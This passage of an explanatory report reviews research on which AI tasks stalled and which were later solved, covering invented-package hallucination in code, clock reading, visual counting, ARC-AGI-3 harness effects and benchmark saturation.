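Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 programming requests that nobody can satisfy. Some require something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others name a package or feature that does not exist. The researchers gave the requests to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, released from 2023 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and agreed with human labels 94% of the time. A model that warned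 of the problem but wrote the code anyway still counted as hallucinating.

| Model size | Mathematically impossible or contradictory | Plausible but nonexistent packages and features | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32B (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and over (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognizing impossible tasks, but only slightly better at recognizing invented packages. Textbooks explain why certain algorithms cannot exist, but hardly any text lists package names that nobody has published, so a model has little basis for telling a plausible invented name from that of an obscure package. When one request mentioned the invented package "dotenv-vault-lite", the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen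 of the 17 models treated the package as real when given the same request.

The 85% is an average over five quite different models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120B wrote code for all 22 nonexistent packages, while MiniMax-M3 did so for half. MiniMax-M3 reasons at great length, and on 28 of the study's 361 prompts, including 8 solvable ones, it reached its 16,384-token limit without answering. Reasoning doesn't always help. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of DeepSeek hallucinated on 68% of all the impossible requests, compared with 37% for an ordinary coding model of the same size.

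In each of the requests behind the 85% figure, the user had already named the package, so the figure does not measure how often model-written code contains invented packages. On 91 similar requests that could be satisfied, the five largest models hallucinated between 0 and 9% of the time. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests phrased as routine documentation work, compared with 44% of those phrased as a quick question. They caught 86% of misspelled names of real packages.

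Even MiniMax-M3 recognizes far fewer than 95% of invented packages. The study is better evidence about model size than about successive generations, although the models up to 32 billion parameters ran in a compressed form, which may exaggerate the benefit of size. Results for Qwen's coding models went from 37% for a 2024 model to 56% for one of similar size in 2025, then to 27% for a larger one in 2026. The study included no closed flagship models and gave the models no tools. A coding agent can look up a package in the registry before recommending it, which would catch most of these errors unless an attacker had already registered the name.

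### Which of these is the best-supported stall?

The evidence that occasional success did not become reliable competence is strongest for summaries by flagship models. FaithJudge compared three OpenAI generations on identical sources and found no clear improvement, and later flagships still had hallucination rates above 10% on Vectara's harder articles. The studies of long answers and code mainly compare model sizes, and *HalluHard*'s finding about later turns concerns turns within a conversation, not generations of models.

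Even so, the evidence for this stall stops in late 2025, and some models have since nearly mastered a related skill. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested models with 204 questions about figures that did not appear in a long document. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing an answer 98.1% of the time and Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, did so every time, but Claude Opus 4.8 did so only 81.4% of the time. Noticing that one figure is missing is easier than keeping every sentence of a summary faithful, but both require a model not to add unsupported claims, so the 2025 rates for summaries may already be out of date for the best models.

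## Can models read a clock or count what is in a picture?

A picture of a clock contains everything needed to read the time, but the leading models misread most clocks until early 2026. By September 2026, the best one read two thirds of the clocks on the standard test correctly, compared with about nine tenths for adults. Clock reading is therefore no longer a stalled task. The evidence on counting is thinner and mostly dates from January 2026.

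Here, a model counts as reliable on a visual task if it does as well as adults on the same pictures. Adults score about 91% on the clock test and 94% on the test of elementary vision described below.

### ClockBench

Alek Safar launched the clock test, ClockBench, in September 2025. He made the pictures from scratch so that they would not overlap with training data, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. He designed 36 clock faces and set each to five different times, making 180 clocks. Some have Roman numerals, mirrored dials or colourful backgrounds, and some have only an hour hand.

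ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* has four questions about each clock, 720 in all. The model must read the time, add or subtract an amount of time, turn one hand by a given angle, and convert the time to another time zone. It must also recognize the 37 clocks that show an impossible time.

At launch, five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly. The best of 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%, while GPT-5 read 8.4% and Grok 4 read 0.7%. An earlier test, *Lost in Time* (Saxena et al., early 2025), used 62 clocks in six styles, and the best model, Gemini 2.0, read 22.6% of them correctly.

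The later ClockBench scores use a slightly different scale. The launch scores appear to be percentages of the 143 clocks that show possible times (13.3% is 19 of 143), while the later ones appear to be percentages of all 180 clocks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 13.3% to 18.9%, presumably because rejecting an impossible clock now earns credit. If so, a program that rejected every clock would score 20.6%, so low scores on the new scale are little evidence that a model can read clocks. The table uses the later scale throughout.

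| Model | Correct (of 180 clocks) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 High | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.2 High | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 High | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.9% |
| People | 90.7% |

The highlights of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) give the often-quoted scores of 50.1% for the top model and 90.1% for people. The chart in the same report gives 50.6% for GPT-5.4 High in March 2026 and 90.7% for people. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the score for GPT-5.6 Sol Max, which led a list of 36 models in September. That model must have read at least 83 of the 143 possible clocks correctly, even if it identified all 37 impossible ones. OpenAI has newer models, so the best score may be higher by now.

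The OpenAI models in the table stayed at 15% or below from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and then the score more than tripled. The jump looks larger in the table than it was, because another version of GPT-5, GPT-5 Chat, had scored 32.8%. Google's scores rose more gradually. Anthropic's had hardly moved by Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude Opus 5 has probably improved a lot. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) chose GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, based on the models' ClockBench results, to check the clocks made by an image generator in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*. They also used a specialised clock-reading network and three people, and the share of images judged correct ranged from 63 to 78% depending on the method.

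### What goes wrong when a model reads a clock

At launch, models made much larger mistakes than people. The median error was three minutes for people, an hour for the best model and about three hours for the weakest. Random guessing would also give a median error of three hours, because a guess on a 12-hour dial is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to six hours out. People made some large mistakes too, which raised their average error to 47 minutes.

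The models had little trouble with the arithmetic. When one had read a clock correctly, it almost always answered the other three questions correctly too. The models read few clocks correctly, and those were probably the easier ones, but Saxena and colleagues found a similar contrast. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 80% of their questions about pictures of calendars but read only 4.8% of their clocks correctly. Some calendar questions, such as those about well-known holidays, may not have required looking closely at the picture. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Most AI struggles to read clocks and calendars*, the models also did no better when a clock had no second hand, which the researchers took as a sign that the models had trouble finding the hands and judging their angles.

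Reading a clock takes several steps. In *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, Fuego (2026) tried to test these steps separately on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. One experiment replaced the clock with a half circle of letters, ten degrees apart, and the models had to name the letter that a line pointed to.

| Length of the line | Opus 4.7 correct | Sonnet 4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the letters | 100% | 94% |
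| Three quarters of the way | 51% | 47% |
| Half of the way | 53% | 27% |

Each figure comes from 185 trials, and the angles were the same at every length. An ordinary hour hand stops well short of the numerals, so this weakness affects the reading of most clocks.

Lengthening the hour hand did not solve the problem, however. On ten clock times with two long hands, each model got only 29 of 50 readings right, partly because the hands were now hard to tell apart. Opus 4.7 swapped the hands at 3:00 and read it as 12:15 every time. The hour hand moves half a degree per minute, so at 12:15 it should be 7.5 degrees past the 12. On this clock, the hand that Opus took for the hour hand pointed exactly at the 12. A careful reader can catch the swap, but only by noticing that difference, which is slightly larger than the 6 degrees between minute marks.

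Fuego then coloured the hour hand red and the minute hand blue and told the models which was which. The models almost stopped swapping the hands, and Sonnet's score rose to 43 of 50 and Opus's to 38. Most of the remaining answers that were wrong were exactly an hour out. Both models read 7:45 as 8:45, for example, because the hour hand was near the 8, although they could explain the correct rule when asked. This is a mistake in interpreting the hand's position, so errors of seeing and reasoning can't be completely separated.

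Ten clock times are too few to estimate error rates precisely, and other companies' models may fail differently. The comparisons between conditions are more useful because only one or two features changed at a time.

### Counting, tracing and spotting the difference

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a broader test from things young children can do. They consulted textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, chose about 100 example pictures, and searched the internet for similar ones. From about 4,000 candidates, they kept 388 questions of 22 types. Annotators had to write out how to solve each question, and two experts had to agree that the picture allowed only one answer.

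Adults scored 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. That was roughly 20 percentage points below six-year-olds in a pilot study. The models ran at their highest reasoning setting where they had one.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count clusters | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 24.1% |
| Count matching patterns | 92.7% | 61.4% | 25.7% | 6.7% |
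| Find the one that differs | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Find the shadow of an object | 100% | 54.4% | 21.7% | 2.9% |
| Follow tangled lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |

Each type has only about 18 questions on average, so a difference of a few points is not meaningful, but the gaps between models are much larger. GPT-5.2 was well behind Gemini at counting and ahead of it at following lines, which suggests that these abilities do not all improve together.

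The results compare models from one period, so they cannot show whether counting had stalled, and Google and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Scores on related tests have risen quickly. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), published in May, the top models scored around 40% at finding the step in an IKEA manual where a given part first appears. According to the same article, visual and spatial reasoning still lagged behind reasoning about text but was improving rapidly. Epoch AI also tracks a test in which the model must find a furniture assembly mistake in a photograph. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to about 80% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). That task requires at least as much spatial understanding as counting, so January's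 counting scores are probably out of date. But a model can improve at one visual task and not at another, and no newer counting result confirms that counting has improved.

### Why do models misperceive simple pictures?

One explanation is that the model loses visual detail before it begins to reason. An encoder typically divides a picture into small squares and turns them into tokens, which the model processes along with the question. If the tokens do not record the exact angle of a thin line, no later reasoning can recover it. This would explain why more reasoning made little difference to models' scores when ClockBench launched.

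Lost detail cannot be the whole explanation, though. The ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B scored 39.4% on ClockBench, while the reasoning version scored 14.4%. The two have the same basic design, so the reasoning version probably received much of the detail it needed but used it badly. Some of Opus 4.7's answers for the shorter lines in Fuego's experiment were also off by 165 or even 180 degrees. If the tokens had merely blurred the angle, the answers should have been off by only a few degrees.

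Chen and colleagues put more weight on the step of turning the picture into words. A child can follow a tangled line with a finger or pencil, while a language model has to describe the route in text and tends to lose the line where it crosses another. To test this, they adapted 280 of the questions so that image and video generators could answer by drawing on the picture. The generators showed promise at following lines and spotting differences but were still unreliable overall.

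Training pictures may also contribute to the errors, because watches in advertisements nearly always show 10:10 and image generators have learned to draw that time. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 generators for pictures of three identical clocks. With no time specified, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. When the prompt gave the times in digits, the 20 current models got all three clocks right in only 34% of images. A drawing of the correct dial raised that to 75%, so the models could often draw the hands correctly when they had a picture to copy. Güzelant and colleagues found an even stronger bias in four older generators, which put both hands within six degrees of the requested position less than 1% of the time.

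This is direct evidence about drawing clocks but only indirect evidence about reading them. The best experiment on reading is in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (2025). Fu, González and colleagues suspected that GPT-4.1 had seen too few clocks set to different times, so they trained it further on 5,000 artificial clock images. It improved on familiar styles but still failed on real photographs, distorted dials and thinner hands. When it confused the two hands, it also became worse at judging their directions. Stanford HAI concludes that the training data matters less than how models combine several visual cues. But 5,000 artificial images are a narrow sample of the world's clocks, so a lack of varied examples could still explain the failures. On ClockBench, accuracy at launch was only 3.2% on faces with Roman numerals, which would also fit a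 shortage of examples.

A model may also give a typical answer and rely too little on the picture. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, without receiving the images. A model can therefore score well on such tests even if it reads images poorly. The evidence from clocks is mixed. The models in Fuego's experiments read 10:10 correctly, as this explanation predicts, but their characteristic mistakes were swapping the hands and getting the hour wrong, and neither moved their answers towards 10:10.

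### Do instructions, zooming and code help?

Warning a model about one mistake can fix it but cause another. Fuego added a sentence to the prompt explaining that the hour is the last numeral the hour hand has passed. Readings of 11:40 became correct in every trial, but both Sonnet and Opus then read 1:15 as 12:15 every time. Sonnet's overall score fell from 86% to 82%, while Opus's rose from 76% to 80%. An earlier attempt that combined written reasoning, advice to check the work and a warning about a known error also made Sonnet slightly worse.

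Cropping and zooming can make a small hand larger, but they don't show which hand is which. A program that has the angles of both hands could work this out by trying each one as the hour hand in the formulas above and keeping the assignment that fits. It would still have to find the hands, which is hard on a mirrored dial with a busy background.

*VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) provides the clearest recent results with such tools, though on a harder kind of picture. It has 161 tasks about scientific images, and models can run code and inspect the images as they work. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64% and answered 103 of the tasks correctly in all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59%. Models often gave wrong answers even after inspecting an image at length. Being able to zoom in and measure was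 therefore not enough to make the best models reliable on these images, although some of the failures may reflect gaps in scientific knowledge. Because all the models had tools, the scores do not measure how much the tools helped.

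## What separates the tasks that stalled from those that were later solved?

In March 2026, no AI model scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that people can learn without instructions. It looked at least as hopeless as any of the stalled tasks, but in November GPT-6.2 scored 100%. Models took far longer to solve planning problems with scrambled names, and OpenAI's models made no clear progress on faithful summaries over three generations.

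### Eight months of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, describes the 135 games in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has worked out so far. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It published 25 games and tests commercial models on 55 others, the "semi-private" set.

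Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. If people who finish a level typically need $h$ actions and the model needs $a$, the level earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as people earns 25%. The official test stops a model at five times the human number, so a level that it barely completes earns 4%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with six levels, a model that finishes only the first, as efficiently as a person, scores 1/21, or about 5%. GPT-5.5's 0.43% in spring 2026 is what a model would get by doing that in one such game out of eleven and finishing nothing else.

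A model counts as reliable here if it scores at least 95%, which requires finishing nearly every level about as efficiently as the people who solved it.

| OpenAI model | Tested in 2026 | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.20% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with its earlier reasoning kept | September | 99.9% |

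The spring failures seemed to come from a lack of understanding. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces, using AI agents to search for mistakes and people to check the findings. The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but drew no general rule from it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 saw within six steps that one key rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the bucket before dipping it. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and sometimes won a level despite misunderstanding how it worked. Opus finished the first level of another game believing that a click teleported its character, and it kept clicking in the second level, which required pushing objects.

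OpenAI then found that the official harness caused much of this. As it explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used "compaction", which summarizes old material when the conversation grows too long. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Pai and Xian had seen the same thing in their MD5 experiment.

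Others got better results from the same models by giving them tools. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a Python program imitating each game, check it against everything seen so far and use it to plan. With this method, GPT-5.5 completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that an agent harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 85.1%. *Schema* (2026) raised the scores of four configurations from 1.2–20.2% to 86.1–99.2%, and concludes that leading models did not lack the ability to understand unfamiliar environments.

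These results come from public games, though, and a harness that works on one game can be useless on another. In the technical report, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on a different one.

The models improved as well. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% can't be fairly compared with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the official harness, now called the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. A controlled study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), found that every version of its harness did better with a stronger model or more reasoning, and that these gains were often larger than the differences between versions.

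ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores at six reasoning effort settings. With the Standard harness, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own memory features, they ranged from 96.7%, with reasoning effort set to "none", to 99.9%. Retaining what it had learned apparently mattered far more to Astra's score than reasoning longer about the next move. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

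By November, several other leading models had passed 95%, including Gemini 4 Carbon (99.1%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (97.7%), according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Many smaller or openly available models were still near the bottom that autumn, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (5.8%), Claude Haiku 5.5 (2.8%) and Muse Spark Open (0.4%). *Results* doesn't give the harness for each score, so part of the difference may again be due to memory.

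### The older ARC puzzles

Progress on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles released in 2019, stalled for years. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Scores stayed below 20% until 2024, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), while language models grew enormously. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained the model on the public training puzzles.

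The foundation replaced the puzzles with harder ones, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. In April, o3 scored about 3%. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

The foundation's explanation is that reasoning models can master any field in which the underlying model knows enough and a program can judge answers exactly. It also suspects that developers trained their models for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, millions of times. The technical report supports this suspicion with an example in which Gemini 3 worked on a puzzle given as a grid of numbers. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

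### Six possible differences

The cases suggest six features that might make a task give way:

1. A program can check answers during training.
2. The model can write out the work in small steps.
3. The error rate per step is low enough for the length of the task.
4. The model has the information it needs.
5. Training and grading reward the wanted behaviour.
6. Developers have a reason to improve the model itself, even if a tool could do the job.

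The entries in the table are judgements, and the sixth column is the least certain because developers rarely disclose what they train on.

| Task | Checker | Small steps | Low error | Information | Reward | Incentive | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with scrambled names | Yes | Yes | On small problems | Yes | Yes | Weak | Gave way from 2024 to 2026 |
| Long arithmetic with working | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Gave way by 2026 |
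| Arithmetic answered at once | Yes | No | No | Yes | Little | Weak | Multiplication still fails after 3 or 4 digits |
| Long procedures with exact rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on harness | Partly | Mixed | Improved without a stall |
| Consistency of agents | Partly | Yes | No | Depends on harness | Partly | Strong | Improved little in two years |
| Naming actions that can never happen | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Unknown | Weak | 13% or less, best models untested |
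| Short factual questions | Yes | No | – | Often missing | Partly | Mixed | Depends on developer |
| Faithful summaries | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Strong | Flagships stalled until at least late 2025 |
| Spotting invented packages | Yes | No | – | Missing without tools | Little | Weak | Larger models little better |
| Reading clocks | Yes | Partly | Not until 2026 | Partly lost | Yes | Weak | Gave way in 2026 |
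| Counting in pictures | Yes | Partly | No | Partly lost | Yes | Mixed | Unknown since January 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong | Gave way from 2025 to 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on harness | Probably | Strong | Gave way in 2026 |

### Checkers and written steps

Every task that was clearly solved has an automatic checker, but faithful summarization, the best-documented task that stalled, does not. This pattern fits the foundation's explanation well.

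A checker isn't enough, however. Arithmetic had a perfect one before language models existed, but GPT-4o still made mistakes in four-digit multiplication. A program can draw any number of clocks with known times, yet OpenAI's flagship models stayed at 15% or below on ClockBench until GPT-5.4. The validator for plans was available while models were failing at scrambled planning problems. Developers lacked a way to use these checkers until about late 2024, when reinforcement learning on written reasoning provided one.

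The evidence for written steps is stronger because experimenters can test the same model, or closely related ones, with and without them. Without written steps, models multiply reliably only up to three or four digits and lose track of a running sum after a few words. With them, the best models multiply numbers of more than ten digits, and GPT-5 could add up lists of 2,176 words. The same pattern appears on ARC-AGI-1, where models without written steps still did badly in March 2026, seven years after the benchmark's release, according to the technical report.

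Reasoning models did not do better with pictures or summaries. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B read fewer clocks correctly than the ordinary version, and DeepSeek-R1 added more unsupported claims to summaries than DeepSeek-V3. Writing more gives a model more room to work, but in a summary it also gives the model more chances to add unsupported claims. On ACPBench Hard, larger models that reasoned at length were hardly better at naming an action that can never become possible. That task has a checker and provides all the necessary facts, so if those two features were sufficient, models should be able to solve it by now. The strongest models may be able to, but nobody has tested them with enough room to reason.

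### How many errors a task can absorb

The third feature is partly the same thing as success, because a model that makes few enough mistakes will finish the task. It is more useful for explaining when a task is solved, because under the $p^n$ formula the score on a long task stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly as errors become rarer.

Task length doesn't explain the failures on clocks, because reading a clock takes very few steps. Suppose it takes four: finding the hands, telling them apart, judging their angles and working out the hour. An overall success rate of 15% would then mean the model gets each step right only about 62% of the time ($0.62^4 \approx 0.15$). At that rate, even a one-step task would fail more than a third of the time.

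Summaries are only slightly longer, but the standard for them is strict. For 95% of twelve-statement summaries to contain no unsupported claims, the model can get only about one statement in 230 wrong.

ARC-AGI-3 is more forgiving than either, which may be one reason it was solved so quickly. A wasted move in a game only lowers the score, while a single wrong digit makes the answer to a multiplication wrong. A model that takes 12 actions on a level where people need 10 still earns 69%. It also sees the effect of each move immediately, so it can correct a false theory before wasting many moves. The chains of mathematics problems in *R-HORIZON* offered no such feedback, and models did far worse on them than they would have if their errors had been independent.

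### Information that never reaches the model

Obscure facts and invented packages differ from most of the other cases because the model lacks the information it needs. Packages are also the clearest case in which a tool changes the task, because a model that can search the package registry doesn't need to have learned its contents.

ARC-AGI-3 shows that a harness can keep needed information from the model even when the task provides it. *When the harness decides success* (2026) tested which part of the memory mattered, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The Provider Adapter scored 72%. A version that summarized old turns and told the model to take notes, but did not return its private reasoning, scored 63%. So most of the benefit came from keeping a record of the game in some form. The four games had a large difference between the harnesses, so the effect on a typical game is probably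 smaller.

How the information is presented may also matter. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one game. Given the level as a grid of 4,096 numbers, the model had not solved it after 200 to 300 actions. Given a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions, and when it could also write code, it needed 6. People need about 10. Banwait concludes that the obstacle was perception, not planning. But each condition was run only once, and the technical report reached the opposite conclusion, because Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% on one game from the same numeric format once it had a good strategy. Banwait's harness, which computes a description of each frame, did help an open model running on a single GPU score 16.53 on the hidden competition games, compared with 1.21 for the winner of the competition's first milestone.

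Summaries are the main exception to this feature. The article is in the prompt, and the flagship models still added things to it.

### What developers reward, and why they bother

The best evidence for the fifth feature comes from experiments that changed only the reward or the training target. Bai and colleagues' small model failed at four-digit multiplication when it learned from the answers alone and succeeded when it also had to predict the running sums. In *R-HORIZON*, training on chains of problems helped with longer chains far more than training on single problems did. With made-up facts, guessing can earn a model more reward than abstaining, and Google's low hallucination rates suggest that a developer can reverse this.

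ARC-AGI-3 is again an odd case. Models taking its official test aren't told that efficiency counts and never see their score, yet Astra used about half as many actions per level as people did. A player who understands a game well will be efficient anyway, so a model doesn't need a separate reward for efficiency.

The technical report predicts that AI will next succeed in fields where companies can assemble the data and expect a return. A tool that already does the job lowers that return. Few customers need a model to multiply without a calculator or to outdo a classical planner, which may be why both tasks were solved only after developers had built training methods for other purposes. A weak incentive can therefore delay a solution without preventing it.

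A strong incentive doesn't guarantee that a task will be solved. Companies use language models to summarize documents every day, and Vectara's leaderboard publicly ranks models on this task, yet several flagship models from late 2025 had error rates above 10% on it. Agents that behave consistently would also be worth a great deal, but current agents don't yet do so.

ARC-AGI-3 offered developers mostly prestige, but that may have been enough incentive to train for it. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, up from the previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public, so Anthropic could have trained on similar games. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It named the hidden rules of a conventional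 puzzle before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that one unusual game may be an isolated setback and that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Anthropic has not explained the ARC-AGI-3 gain.

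Across all the cases, three features together best distinguish the tasks that were later solved from those that stalled: there is a way to check the answer, the work can be written out in small steps, and the necessary information reaches the model. Planning, arithmetic with written working and the ARC tests have all three, at least with a suitable harness. Summarization lacks a reliable check, and questions about obscure facts fail because the model doesn't have the information. Clock reading fits the pattern poorly because it was later solved even though written reasoning had helped little.

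The table has 13 cases, and six yes-or-no features allow 64 combinations, so some combination would very likely separate the stalled tasks from the solved ones by chance. The cases also aren't independent, because a handful of models account for most of the rows and one change in training probably led to several of the successes. The experiments that changed one feature and kept the model the same deserve more weight than the pattern in the table.

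### What happens to benchmarks in general

A larger sample could help. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks, but they used the scores of the top five models to measure whether each benchmark still separates the best models, not how long it took to solve.

Let $s_1$ be the highest of these scores and $s_5$ the lowest. The gap between them is divided by its standard error, $\mathrm{SE}$, which estimates how large a gap chance could produce. The saturation index is then

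$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

The index is 1 if the five models tie, which makes $R$ 0, and close to 0 if the gap is much larger than chance would produce. It was 0.7 or more, meaning high or very high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend is weak enough to be due to chance. In a statistical model that also accounted for other properties, however, age and the number of test questions were the most consistent predictors. Neither keeping the test questions private nor the choice between multiple-choice and open answers made a clear difference, although only four of the benchmarks kept their questions private. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to a test that stays the same, but note that their data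 cannot establish the cause.

A test's saturation index depends on its number of questions as well as the models' scores, so saturation is not the same as mastery. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 80%. With 100 questions, the study's formula gives an index of 0.67, just short of high saturation. With 10,000 questions, it gives 0.02, because the larger test measures the same abilities more precisely.

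The index also does not depend on how high the scores are. Five models that all score 5% would get an index of 1, the same as five that all score 99%. Akhtar and colleagues accept that in practice it is often hard to tell stagnation at a low score from saturation, because nobody knows the highest score that a flawed test allows. So the 29 benchmarks are not necessarily solved tasks. Even when models tie near the top, their success may be fragile, as with planning that depends on familiar names.

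Several models now score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says this does not prove general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

### Is it only a matter of time?

The simplest rival to all six features is that some tasks are harder than others and models keep getting better. Ho and colleagues built a statistical model of this kind. It gives each AI model $m$ one number for capability, $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ one for difficulty, $D_b$. A benchmark's expected score follows an S-shaped curve,

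$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply the score rises. If $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$ goes up in equal steps of 2, from −6 to 4, the scores are 0.2%, 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Someone watching the first two would see a stall, although the model improves by the same amount each time.

ARC-AGI-3 partly fits. For OpenAI's four scores with the official harness, $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$ comes to −6.2, −5.4, −2.5 and 0.5. The last two steps are almost exactly equal, so Astra's leap from 7.8% to 62.7% was no larger on this scale than the rise from 0.43% to 7.8% that preceded it. The first step was much smaller. (The calculation is rough, because these scores also measure efficiency.)

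On this reading, a stalled task is simply one that is still too hard for the models or that nobody has tested lately. The second possibility is serious because the comparison of OpenAI's summaries ends with models from early 2025 and the counting scores are from January 2026. Since then, models have improved greatly at nearly everything researchers have retested.

But a single scale of capability cannot explain differences between models of similar strength. GPT-5.4 read 50.6% of the clocks in March 2026, while Claude Opus 4.6, another leading model of early 2026, read 8.9%. In autumn 2026, of the factual questions each model did not get right, Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to 11% and Claude Fable 5.1 to 69%. On Vectara's articles, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made fewer errors than any flagship. Astra's score also depended on its memory, which is unrelated to the date.

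*ProbeLLM* (2026) groups the mistakes of successive models by type and finds that some types disappear in newer versions while others persist. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) identifies visual skills that stayed hard for every size of model it tested. However, it tested only small open models, and the result also depended on which model wrote the questions. When a larger model wrote them, one model's failure rate at recognizing parts of a computer screen rose from 23.5% to 50%.

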